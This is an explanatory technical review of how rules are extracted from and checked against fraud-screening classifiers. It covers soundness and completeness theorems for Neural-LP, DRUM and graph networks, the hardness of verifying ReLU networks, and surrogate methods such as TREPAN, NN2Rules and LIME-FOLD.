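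Frequent updates make audits harder. If a customer complains in June about a payment the bank blocked in March, the current rules may no longer flag it, or may flag it for another reason. With a new batch every two weeks, the bank would have replaced or supplemented its rules about six times in between. So it has to keep each version of the rules, with their order, predicate definitions and the dates that version ran.

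### Whether anyone uses ILP for screening

Vorobyev and Krivitskaya's rules ran in a real bank, but they came from decision trees, not ILP. In 2024, Wolfson and Acar knew of no earlier use of ∂ILP for fraud detection. They conclude that it "seems insufficient" for real-world use, mainly because it uses too much memory and needs other methods to supply its true-or-false inputs. They also assume, but did not test, that people with a basic knowledge of logic programming can read its rules.

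A limited search of research preprints from June 2024 onwards found no other application of ILP to fraud or laundering, and no documented deployment. A bank or software vendor could be using ILP without publishing anything about it.

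## Mathematical results on whether rules can match a network

In the tests above, the rules raised the alerts themselves. When a neural network raises them instead, rules extracted from it may not match its decisions on future payments. Since 2022, a group of logicians, mostly at Oxford, has worked out which guarantees are possible. For two well-known rule-learning networks, the usual extraction method can guarantee that the rules are sound, meaning they never flag anything the network doesn't, but not that they are complete, meaning they flag everything the network does. Some of these networks have no equivalent set of ordinary rules. Simpler networks do have one, and on some benchmarks they are just as accurate.

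The benchmarks are knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts about how people, words or places are related. A model receives an incomplete graph and predicts the missing facts. Payment records can take the same form, with accounts in place of people, but none of the experiments in this section used payment data.

### How Neural-LP and DRUM reach a prediction

Neural-LP predicts facts by following chains of relations, for example from a customer to an account she paid and on to something known about that account. Each possible chain corresponds to a rule, and the network learns a weight for it. Tena Cucala and colleagues rewrote the network's matrix calculations as a sum over these rules:

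score = Σ (weight of the rule × number of ways its conditions match the data)

The network predicts a fact if the score exceeds a threshold, β. DRUM, a successor that usually performs better, combines several sub-models and can also follow relations backwards. Wang and colleagues proved that its predictions still depend on the same kind of sum.

The difficulty comes from the number of matches. The following example adapts Wang and colleagues' model of flu contacts to payments. (It uses one-place predicates such as `reported(Y)` to keep the rules short, whereas both networks handle only relations between two things.) Suppose that just one rule has any weight:

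`suspicious(X) ← paid(X,Y), reported(Y)`

The rule's weight is 1 and β is 1.5. If Anna has paid Bob, whom the bank has reported, the rule matches once, and a score of 1 is too low for an alert. If she has also paid Carl, another reported customer, the rule matches twice, and the score of 2 triggers an alert. The network therefore flags a customer only for paying at least two reported customers. Paying Bob twice makes no difference, because the data contain the fact `paid(anna, bob)` only once.

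The standard method prints every rule whose weight exceeds a cut-off, γ, which the user chooses.

| Reported accounts Anna paid | Score | Network | Rules printed at γ = 1.5 | Rules printed at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | no alert | no alert | alert |
| Bob and Carl | 2 | alert | no alert | alert |

The method produces no rule at the higher cut-off, so the alert for two payments has no explanation. At the lower cut-off, it produces the rule above, which is unsound because it also flags customers who have paid only one reported account.

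Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the printed rules are always sound if γ is at least as high as β. Each printed rule then has a weight above β, so a single match takes the score past the threshold, and other rules can't lower the score because no weight is negative. At any lower γ, some networks yield unsound rules. Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM. A bank using either network could therefore ensure that the conditions in every rule it showed were enough to cause an alert.

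### Why ordinary rules can't count to two

A better printing method wouldn't help in the example, because no Datalog program is equivalent to that network. To see why, suppose somebody had written one. Given the facts

`paid(anna, bob)`, `paid(anna, carl)`, `reported(bob)`, `reported(carl)`

the program would have to flag Anna, as the network does. Now replace Carl's name with Bob's throughout. The four facts shrink to two, `paid(anna, bob)` and `reported(bob)`. Every rule that applied before still applies, since it can use Bob wherever it used Carl, and a Datalog rule has no way to require that two of its variables stand for different accounts. The program therefore still flags Anna. But the network doesn't, because she has now paid only one reported account. The program is unsound, so it wasn't equivalent after all. (If it mentioned Carl by name, the same argument would work with an account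 that it doesn't mention.)

Wang and colleagues solve this by extending Datalog with inequalities. In the payment example, the repaired rule is:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(X,Z1), reported(Z1), paid(X,Z2), reported(Z2), Z1 ≠ Z2`

The rule matches the network exactly, as long as different names refer to different things. In payment data, two names may refer to the same thing. If Bob held two reported accounts and Anna paid both, the network and the rule would both flag her. An analyst who paraphrased the rule as "she paid two reported customers" would be wrong, because both accounts belong to Bob.

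The repair is easy here because only one rule has any weight. A trained network usually has weight spread over many rules, and several weak ones can add up to an alert. Suppose that sharing a phone number with a reported customer has a weight of 0.8. One payment to a reported account and one shared phone number together score 1.8, which is enough for an alert, although neither is enough alone. An equivalent set of rules has to cover every combination of matches that reaches the threshold.

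The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible rule bodies. The benchmark WN18RR v2 has only 10 relations, but a chain of one or two relations, each followed forwards or backwards, can take 20 + 20² = 420 forms. Even if a combination could only include or omit each form, each predicate would have 2⁴²⁰ possible combinations, a number with 127 digits. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also has to try different numbers of matches for each form. They proved that it always produces equivalent rules, but acknowledge that it can be impractical and that the rules may be too long to interpret easily.

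### How many predictions the usual rules explain

Wang and colleagues also measured how incomplete DRUM's usual rules are in practice. They printed sound rules, with γ equal to β, for 12 benchmarks at four thresholds each. The rules derived at most 6.25 per cent of the network's predictions, and none in five of the 48 tests. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that Neural-LP's rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the predictions on two groups of benchmarks, and typically between 5 and 30 per cent on a third.

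If a screening system behaved like DRUM, at least 93 of every 100 alerts would reach the analyst without a rule. The bank could lower γ to produce more rules, but then some might be unsound.

Tena Cucala and colleagues explain that few rules in their Neural-LP networks could reach the threshold alone because a rule's weight was the product of seven learned numbers, most of them below 0.5 (0.5⁷ is only about 0.008). Most predictions therefore came from adding up many small contributions.

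A bank may only need rules that explain the alerts it has raised, rather than rules that cover every possible payment. Wang and colleagues offer a second algorithm for this. For each prediction on a given dataset, it collects all the chains that lead to that prediction and writes them into a single rule, with as many copies of each chain as the network needs. The resulting rules are sound and cover every prediction on that dataset. The algorithm took less than three minutes on each benchmark.

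Wang and colleagues recommend this method for data that change infrequently, so a bank would have to keep running it as payments arrived. Its rules can also mislead. If Anna had paid two reported accounts and also shared a phone number with a third reported customer, her rule would list the phone number along with the payments, even though the payments alone were enough to trigger the alert. The rule would be sound, but she might wrongly conclude that changing her phone number would have prevented the alert.

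### Networks that do have equivalent rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues simplified the network instead. Their max-Neural-LP scores a prediction by its strongest single match rather than the sum of all matches. It can't count matches or combine weak evidence, so Datalog rules can express everything it does. Listing every rule with a weight above the threshold β gives a program equivalent to the network. Max-Neural-LP performed about as well as the original Neural-LP on the benchmarks.

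Wang and colleagues made the same change to DRUM and called the result MMDRUM. They also tried an intermediate version, SMDRUM, which doesn't count matches but still adds the scores of its three sub-models. SMDRUM always has an equivalent set of rules, but extracting them can take exponential time. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for five of the 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
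|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR v2 (relations between English words) | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| NELL-995 v1 (facts gathered from web pages) | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| FB15k-237 v1 (general facts from an online database) | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Family (family relations) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM came within two points of DRUM, or beat it, on eight of the 13 benchmarks, but did much worse than DRUM on the other five (all four WN18RR benchmarks and NELL-995 v1). It scored higher than the original Neural-LP on 11 of the 13.

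The losses had different causes. On WN18RR v2, MMDRUM found slightly more of the missing facts than DRUM, but only 57 per cent of its predictions were right, compared with 100 per cent of DRUM's. In screening, this would mean many more false alerts. On NELL-995 v1, all of MMDRUM's predictions were right, but it found only 19 per cent of the missing facts, compared with 76 per cent for DRUM. SMDRUM found 70 per cent, so combining the sub-models' evidence seems to have mattered more there than counting matches.

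Detecting money laundering often depends on counting transactions. One cash deposit of $9,500 may mean nothing, but ten in a fortnight suggest that somebody is avoiding the $10,000 reporting limit. MMDRUM couldn't learn this from the individual deposits. Somebody would have to add a fact such as "this customer made at least five large cash deposits this month", so the bank would already have to suspect the pattern.

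### When more facts can cancel an alert

Adding facts to a Datalog program never removes a conclusion, because new facts can make more rules apply but can't stop a rule from applying. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Neural-LP and DRUM are also monotonic because their weights are never negative, but most neural networks are not.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies a popular type of network for graphs. The network represents each node, such as an account, by a list of numbers. Each layer updates this list by adding weighted numbers from the node's neighbours, with separate weights for each type of relation. Some of these weights are usually negative.

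Suppose a network adds 1 to a customer's score for paying a reported account, subtracts 0.3 for each salary payment received, and flags scores of 0.5 or more. A customer who has paid one reported account gets an alert, but two salary payments would reduce her score to 0.4 and cancel it. The rule `suspicious(X) ← paid(X,Y), reported(Y)` would still flag her, so it is unsound. Adding conditions doesn't help, because a Datalog rule can't require a fact to be absent. Enough salary payments will outweigh any facts the rule requires, so no Datalog rule that raises this alert can be sound.

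Morris and colleagues turned this argument into a test. It searches for a pattern of extra facts that lowers the network's output further with each added copy, and if it finds one, that output has no sound Datalog rules. The researchers trained standard networks on a range of benchmarks, with ten runs for each, and the test found such a pattern for every output of every network. One benchmark, WN-superhier, consisted largely of the consequences of simple rules of the form "if R(x,y), then S(x,y)". The network reached 99.66 per cent accuracy on it but still had no sound rules.

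Extra facts that break a rule may matter more in fraud screening than elsewhere, because criminals choose their own payments. In other fields, those facts may be so numerous or strange that they never occur, and the rule could still agree with the network on all real data. But if salaries lower the network's score, a launderer can route a few fake ones through the account, and an analyst who had only the rule would expect an alert that never came. The proof doesn't give the number of extra payments needed, so the bank would have to find it by testing the network.

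Morris and colleagues also trained networks in which they reset every negative weight to zero after each training step. These networks are monotonic, which makes checking a rule remarkably easy. To check the rule about reported accounts, a validator gives the network just two facts, `paid(a,b)` and `reported(b)`. If the network flags a, the rule is sound, because any other file in which the rule applies contains the same pattern, and further facts can't lower the score. (The validator must also try the case in which a and b are the same account.)

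On three standard benchmarks, the monotonic networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones, although Morris and colleagues had little data for choosing the thresholds, which may explain part of the difference. The restriction hurt performance when the data contained exceptions. Morris and colleagues built a dataset that mixes simple rules with rules of the form "if R(x,y), and y has no S relation to anything, then T(x,y)". They also trained compromise versions by setting small weights to zero until a chosen share of the outputs were monotonic.

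| Monotonic outputs | Accuracy | Built-in simple rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 0% |
| 9% | 79.5% | 0% |
| 27% | 71.1% | 8% |
| 55% | 69.6% | 30% |
| 100% | 66.9% | 52% |

Fraud screening relies heavily on exceptions, such as the Eastern European bank's releasing rules. A monotonic network can't learn such an exception unless its input data includes the absence of something as a fact, as in Wolfson and Acar's negated columns.

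*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the approach to networks that predict a relation between two things by combining their lists of numbers in a scoring function. It gives procedures for finding equivalent programs for some monotonic versions of these networks, and reports that requiring monotonicity either lowered performance slightly or raised it.

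### Networks that average over neighbours

Many graph networks average the numbers from a node's neighbours instead of adding them. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) proved that some of these networks have no equivalent program even in first-order logic, which is much more expressive than Datalog and includes "not", "every" and "≠". One such network makes its prediction only if at least half of a node's neighbours have a certain property. A network like this might flag an account if at least half of the accounts it deals with have been reported by the bank. First-order logic can't express this condition because it can't compare two quantities of unlimited size.

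Like Morris and colleagues, Morris and Horrocks allowed no negative weights. But averaging still lets new facts lower a score, and this severely limits which Datalog rules can be sound. If this rule is sound for an averaging network,

`suspicious(X) ← paid(X,Y), reported(Y)`

then so is this one:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(X,Y)`

Suppose Anna has paid one reported account and a million ordinary ones. The first rule applies to her, so if it is sound, the network must flag her. But one account in a million has almost no effect on an average, so the network must also flag her for the ordinary payments alone. The rule can therefore be sound only if the network flags everybody who has ever paid anyone. Morris and Horrocks proved this for a much larger class of rules, and the payment version is an adaptation.

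Morris and Horrocks found another way to explain individual predictions. Their method describes everything within as many steps of the account as the network has layers, including the exact number of neighbours of each type and what is known about each one. An explanation might read, "Anna is a new customer who has paid exactly two accounts, one of which the bank has reported." Specifying the exact number prevents the dilution. They proved that such a rule is always sound and that every prediction has one.

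On LUBM, a set of facts about universities, these explanations averaged 25 conditions, or 11 when the method first searched for a simpler sound rule. Simple rules explained all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, so a few extremely long explanations presumably account for much of the average of 11. A customer with hundreds of payees could expect a very long explanation, since the full description covers every payee, including those who made no difference, without showing which ones did.

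Some of the simpler rules were absurd, because a sound rule describes what the network does even when the network is wrong. One network had learned that everything is a publication. On average, the LUBM networks had two sound rules with no conditions, and the networks for another benchmark, FB237v1, had 29. The LUBM networks were still correct about 91 per cent of the time. One network had correctly learned that research assistants are graduate students, but had also wrongly learned that all graduate students are research assistants. A bank would quickly notice a network that flagged every account, but it might not notice one that flagged everybody who had paid a certain charity. A validator with a list of sound rules could find that error before a customer complained.

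### The difficulty of checking a single rule

Many fraud classifiers don't use graphs and instead score one row of numbers per payment. A common type of neural network for this uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network always has a finite set of rules that describes exactly when it raises an alert. For any given pattern of on and off units, the score is a weighted sum of the columns, so each pattern could in principle have its own rule. But a network with 1,000 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and the rules' conditions would compare weighted sums of many columns, not single amounts. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, also proved that no finite set of rules of the usual kinds can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network for every input unless that output is constant.

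A validator might check only one extracted rule, such as "every transfer above €10,000 to a new payee raises an alert". Wurm proved that checking such a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. If the rule is false, there is always a short proof that it is false, which a computer can verify quickly. But a method that quickly checked every rule against every ReLU network would also quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

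The first part is fairly intuitive, because one payment that breaks the rule is enough to refute it. Wurm's proof of failure records which units are on and off for such a payment. A computer can then verify the proof quickly by solving a system of linear conditions. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that exists for every true rule.

For the second part, Wurm turned logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of q clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. It works in three stages:

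1. It converts each input into a signal for "true", which is positive only above one half, and a signal for "false", which is positive only below one half.
2. It adds the three signals that belong to each clause and caps the total at 1.
3. It adds the clause totals and subtracts q − 1.

The output can reach 1 only if every clause total is 1, which requires a solution to the puzzle. So the rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A quick method for checking all such rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Checking rules is equally hard for networks that use only true-or-false values, so turning transaction amounts into predicates doesn't remove the difficulty.

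This result concerns the hardest cases, so checking a rule against a particular bank's network need not be slow. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that complete verifiers, which either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, already exist and are compared in a yearly competition. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from the activity of a network's units and includes an option for proving them. Such software might well be able to handle a small fraud network with a few dozen inputs.

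Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that no exact verifier can be fast on average, even on networks whose weights have undergone small random changes, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The hard cases are therefore not just rare exceptions. If a check never finishes, the bank can still test the rule on many payments. These tests could refute the rule by finding a counterexample, but they couldn't prove it, however many it passed.

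Graph networks can be even harder to check. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) includes a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for ReLU graph networks on undirected graphs. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) covers networks that store numbers with limited precision and use a summary of the whole graph. An algorithm can check these networks, but in the worst case it takes exponential time, even if it guesses correctly at every choice. The two-fact test is therefore a considerable advantage of monotonic networks, and a bank that wanted provable rules might accept some loss of accuracy for it.

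### What remains unproved about ∂ILP

None of these theorems covers ∂ILP, the only differentiable ILP system that researchers have tried on fraud data. Wang and colleagues left ∂ILP to future work, and a search for later analyses found no proof that it is sound or complete. *ANDRE* (2026) presents a newer differentiable ILP system and reports better rule extraction than earlier systems, but its evidence is experimental.

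The rules that ∂ILP prints can be incomplete, as the earlier example of account c showed. But the proof about counting doesn't apply to ∂ILP, which uses only the strongest match for Y and so wouldn't distinguish one reported payee from two. Its weights also can't be negative. For a fixed number of inference steps, an equivalent Datalog program may therefore always exist. But that program would have to cover every combination of weak rules that reaches the threshold, and it could be far longer than the two or three rules that ∂ILP usually prints.

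Research on related systems suggests training the model so that extracting rules at the end requires little rounding. *DiPRL* (2026), which concerns programs that control an agent's actions, reports that extracting a single program from a weighted mixture can reduce performance, and that further training may not recover it. Its method instead pushes the mixture towards a single program during training. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further by building networks from units that can correspond exactly to logical formulas. If every unit meets a stated condition, the formula matches the network exactly; otherwise, the method measures how far the two differ. A bank whose network met the condition could print the formula as an exact description of the network, though an analyst might still find it too long to read.

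## Experiments that extract rules from trained classifiers

Where no proof is available, researchers extract rules from a trained classifier and measure how often the two agree. Even a short list of rules often agrees with the classifier on more than 90 per cent of cases. This gives a bank only limited reassurance, because the rules can still miss most alerts, fail on the cases the classifier gets wrong, or cite facts the classifier ignores. None of the experiments below extracted rules from a fraud or money-laundering model, so they help identify what can go wrong but are less useful for estimating how often it would.

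### Two ways to extract rules

A bank can extract rules from its classifier by fitting them to the classifier's inputs and outputs or by deriving them from its weights. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in 1995, is a well-known early example of the first approach. It grows a decision tree that predicts a network's outputs instead of the true labels, and each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule. When too few training cases reach a branch, TREPAN generates more and uses the network to label them.

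*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) derives rules from the weights. Its worked example is a network that judges whether tomatoes are ripe, but the same arithmetic works for payments. Suppose a network receives a payment's type (transfer or card) and its size (small, medium or large). It has two hidden units, which simplify to:

n₁ = ReLU(3 × transfer + sizeable − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(transfer + sizeable − 1)

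Here "transfer" is 1 for a transfer and 0 for a card payment, "sizeable" is 1 for a medium or large payment and 0 for a small one, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network raises an alert if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1.

| Payment | n₁ | n₂ | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer, medium or large | 1 | 1 | yes |
| transfer, small | 0 | 0 | no |
| card, medium or large | 0 | 0 | no |
| card, small | 0 | 0 | no |

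The rule `alert(X) ← transfer(X), sizeable(X)` is therefore equivalent to the network. NN2Rules finds such rules without trying every payment. For each unit, it looks for partial descriptions of a payment that determine whether the unit is on or off. For example, "card payment" is enough to switch n₁ off. While a unit is on, its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so NN2Rules can carry that sum and its conditions into the next layer and repeat the process. Amounts must first be sorted into ranges so that the number of possible inputs is finite, which guarantees that an equivalent set of rules exists.

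To combine conditions quickly, NN2Rules puts the inputs in a fixed order, and a rule can include an input only if it includes all the earlier ones. If the recipient's country came first, the rules would name countries even if the country had no effect on the network's output. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order splits rules into longer, narrower ones. Rules that are equivalent to the network could therefore mislead an analyst, as with the payment to Kenya in the first section.

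Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four public datasets, using networks with only nine hidden units. They compared the full rule list with a pruned list that omits rules covering no training case, and with a simplified version of TREPAN that learns only from the network's training data.

| Dataset | Full list, rules | Pruned list, rules | Fidelity, pruned list | Fidelity, simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
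| Adult (who earns over $50,000) | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception (who uses it) | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery (who gets a place) | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars (which are acceptable) | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list always has a fidelity of 100 per cent. But on the Adult data it has about seven times as many rules as the 1,793 needed to memorise every distinct positive case in the training data. Nobody could read it as an explanation of the network, although software could look up the rule that covers a particular case.

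### Agreement on the classifier's mistakes

Lal and Mithal also measured agreement on the test cases that the network got wrong. On the Cars data, simplified TREPAN agreed with the network on 95.1 per cent of all cases but on only 38.5 per cent of its errors. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing 13 errors, of which the TREPAN tree reproduced five. The pruned NN2Rules list reproduced seven.

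A surrogate fitted to training data learns the common patterns, but a network's errors often come from patterns that are rare in the data or that the network has learned wrongly. The original TREPAN might do better because it generates extra cases.

Pruning can cause the same problem. On the Nursery data, removing 38 of the 280 rules lowered overall fidelity by only 1.5 percentage points but reduced agreement on the network's errors to 53.1 per cent. On the Adult data, the pruned list still matched 98.2 per cent of the errors. The Nursery result contradicts Lal and Mithal's conclusion that users can safely prune the rules.

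These errors matter in screening because an honest customer whom the network wrongly flags is more likely than a fraudster to demand a reason. If the surrogate rules don't flag her payment, the bank has no rule to show her.

### Using Aleph to explain one prediction

To explain a classifier with ILP, researchers learn rules from the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. Two such methods also use LIME, which estimates how much each input mattered to a single prediction. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of a case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

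LIME's list of important inputs can't express relations. If it highlights a green block and a blue block in an image, a reader can't tell whether the network needs both blocks or needs the green one to be on the left. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, therefore combine LIME with Aleph, the ILP system that generalises from one example. They explain a network's verdict on an image of coloured squares as follows:

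1. LIME picks the squares that mattered most, usually three.
2. Software records their colours and relative positions as facts.
3. For each relation, the software swaps the two squares and runs the network again. If the score is still at least 0.8, the altered image becomes a positive example; otherwise it becomes a negative one.
4. Aleph learns a rule from the original and altered images.

In the first test, the network had learned to recognise images in which a green square was to the left of a blue one. For one such image, the method produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found the correct rule. In the second test, the network recognised towers with a blue base and two more squares, one green and one cyan, stacked on it in either order. The method produced 11 examples, and Aleph found a rule that was right for nine of them. It required only that the cyan square stand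 on something. When Rabold and colleagues kept four squares instead of three, the new rule required only that the cyan square be somewhere above the blue one. They describe both rules as too general.

A bank could try something similar by reversing a payment's direction or changing its recipient and scoring the account again. It would have to update everything that depends on the change, such as balances and payment counts, and use its own alert threshold, because a rule learned with a cut-off of 0.8 wouldn't explain why an account was flagged at 0.6. The choice of predicates would also limit which rules could be learned. If the network had relied on how far a square was from the edge of the image, Aleph's rules couldn't have shown this, because it had no predicate for distance.

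### Using FOLD to explain boosted trees

Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, try to explain a whole XGBoost classifier. For every training case, they take XGBoost's prediction as the label, use LIME to find the inputs that mattered most, and discard the other facts. The ILP system FOLD then learns rules from the remaining facts. They call the combination LIME-FOLD.

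FOLD learns a general rule with exceptions. On account data it might produce:

`suspicious(X) ← new(X), not exception(X)`

`exception(X) ← salaried(X)`

The algorithm starts with a rule that covers everything and adds the conditions that best separate positive from negative examples. When no further condition helps, it swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the cases the first rule wrongly covers. It treats any remaining cases as noise and lists them by name.

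Shakerin and Gupta compared three methods on ten small public datasets, including one on credit applications. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Aleph with LIME | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| FOLD with LIME | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

LIME-FOLD produced the fewest rules on eight of the ten datasets. In *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, Shakerin (2019) reports that it also reduced the number of rules for the Adult data, which weren't among the ten, from nearly 130 with Aleph to six. Adding LIME to Aleph left its average F1 unchanged, so LIME-FOLD's improvement may come mostly from FOLD's ability to learn exceptions. Testing FOLD without LIME would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

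Discarding facts creates a problem for anyone re-running the rules. Suppose a new account receives a salary, but LIME doesn't rank the salary among the inputs that mattered. The fact `salaried(a)` is then discarded, FOLD treats it as false, and the rules above flag the account, though they would clear it on the bank's full records. An auditor would therefore have to run LIME on every account before applying the rules, and because LIME alters cases at random, two runs might select different facts. Shakerin and Gupta also point out that LIME ignores interactions between inputs. Shakerin has since developed SHAP-FOLD, which uses a different measure of importance and groups cases in which the same facts drove the prediction.

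### Scores for agreement and scores for accuracy

Bonasera and Carrizosa describe two reasons for extracting rules. One is to explain a classifier, in which case the rules should be judged by their fidelity to it. The other is to replace the classifier with one that people can read, in which case accuracy on the true labels matters. Papers often report both scores in similar tables, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

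Lal and Mithal report accuracy and fidelity separately. Rabold and colleagues measure their rules' agreement with the network, and only on the few examples Aleph had learned from. Shakerin and Gupta trained FOLD on XGBoost's labels but don't specify whether their scores compare its rules with those labels or with the true ones. If the scores use XGBoost's labels, LIME-FOLD's "accuracy" of 0.91 is fidelity and can't be compared with the 0.85 for Aleph, which learned from the original data.

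Similar accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. On the Contraception data, simplified TREPAN was right in 65.1 per cent of cases and the network in 64.7 per cent, yet they disagreed in 6.4 per cent. If a bank reported only that its surrogate rules were as accurate as its network, it would hide the alerts that only one of them raised.

### Why fidelity misleads when alerts are rare

Suppose a network screens a million payments and raises 1,300 alerts. If surrogate rules reproduce half of those alerts and raise no others, they disagree with the network on 650 payments, so their fidelity is 1 − 650/1,000,000, or 99.935 per cent. The empty rule list from the first section disagrees on 1,300 payments, and its fidelity is 99.87 per cent, less than a tenth of a percentage point lower.

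| Surrogate rules | Alerts reproduced | Extra flags | Fidelity | F1 against the network's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 99.87% | 0 |
| miss half the alerts | 650 | 0 | 99.935% | 0.67 |
| flag twice as many payments | 1,300 | 1,300 | 99.87% | 0.67 |
| nearly match the network | 1,287 | 13 | 99.997% | 0.99 |

The rules in the third row reproduce every alert but have the same fidelity as the empty list, because they also flag 1,300 payments that the network let through.

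*Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) reports rules extracted from a classifier that identifies news posts about atheism, which make up 4.24 per cent of the data. The rules had a fidelity of 96.38 per cent, but their F1 against the classifier's own labels was 32.68 per cent. Ramon and colleagues had set the classifier to label about the same share of posts as positive, so an empty rule list would have had a fidelity of roughly 95.8 per cent. The extracted rules beat that by less than one percentage point.

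A bank should instead report agreement separately for three groups of payments:

- **Alerts.** It should give the share of the network's alerts that the rules reproduce, and the share of the rules' flags that the network also raised.
- **Known errors.** These are alerts that investigators later cleared, together with frauds that the network missed.
- **Payments near the threshold.** Here a small change in the payment would change the decision, so rules that put the boundary in the wrong place will give customers false counterfactuals.

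To measure agreement near the threshold, the bank could test the rules on the 1,300 alerts and the 1,300 unflagged payments with the highest scores. On this set, the empty rule list would agree with the network in 50 per cent of cases and the rules that miss half the alerts in 75 per cent, and both figures are much more informative than 99.9 per cent.

### Rules for behavioural data

The study by Ramon and colleagues is also useful because behavioural data, like payment records, can describe each person by thousands of separate actions. They used seven behavioural datasets and two collections of text. One dataset contains supermarket purchases, which a classifier uses to predict whether a customer is under 30. Each of the classifier's 23,719 inputs records purchases of one product, and almost all are zero for any given customer.

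Ramon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all the inputs. They then fitted a decision tree to its predictions, limiting the tree to at most 32 rules of up to five conditions each. A rule about a single product covers few customers, so they also tried automatically grouping related inputs into "metafeatures", such as a set of products that people tend to buy together.

Metafeatures raised fidelity on eight of the nine datasets. Across all nine, fidelity rose by an average of 6.05 percentage points and F1 against the classifier's labels by 16.47 points. The largest improvement was in predicting which Flickr photographs would attract many comments. Rules about single inputs had 63.23 per cent fidelity and an F1 of 0.84 per cent, so they hardly ever predicted a popular photograph. With metafeatures, fidelity rose to 83.69 per cent and F1 to 78.09 per cent. On the supermarket data,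 which most resemble payment data, fidelity rose only from 68.72 to 69.39 per cent.

Ramon and colleagues also repeated the extraction on ten slightly different samples and measured how many inputs any two sets of rules had in common, as a share of all the inputs in either. In the supermarket data, this overlap averaged 20 per cent for rules about single products and 77 per cent for rules that used metafeatures. When the overlap is low, an auditor who repeated the extraction would get a noticeably different account of the same classifier. On four datasets, however, metafeatures made the rules less stable.

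Metafeatures also weaken the link between a rule and the classifier, because the classifier never receives the groups as inputs. A bank might tell a customer that her share of payments to gambling sites was too high when her score depended on only one of those sites. If she stopped using the other gambling sites, her score might not change.

### What rounding weights into rules costs

Some networks, such as ∂ILP, have weights that resemble logical rules from the start. Researchers have to round these weights to write the network out as rules, and several have measured how much the rounding reduces accuracy.

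In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) trained a network to identify bird species from attributes such as bill colour. They then removed unimportant weights, retrained the rest, and rounded each remaining weight to "required", "forbidden" or "irrelevant". Their score is 1 if the model names only the right species, and lower if it also names others or misses the right one.

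| Number of species | Trained network | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.225 |

With 200 species, the network still scored 0.948 after retraining, so the rounding caused nearly all of the drop in score. The task was easy because the researchers had cleaned the data so that all birds of a species had the same attributes. An ordinary decision tree also identified every bird correctly.

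Baugh and colleagues attribute the loss to the requirement that the rules choose exactly one species. Screening usually involves a single yes-or-no decision, so the loss might be much smaller for a bank. On reports about space shuttle problems, where several labels can apply at once, rounding never changed F1 by more than 0.015. With 15 labels, F1 fell from 0.177 for the trained network to 0.097 for the printed rules, but nearly all of that drop came from removing weights and retraining.

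*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) reports a smaller average drop on 12 ordinary datasets, where a network called MLLP had an average F1 of 0.87 and the rules printed from it had 0.84. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75 on the Adult data but rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank's marketing data. These scores use the true labels, so they don't measure how often the rules and the network disagree. The two must have disagreed on at least some of the marketing cases, even though rounding improved the score.

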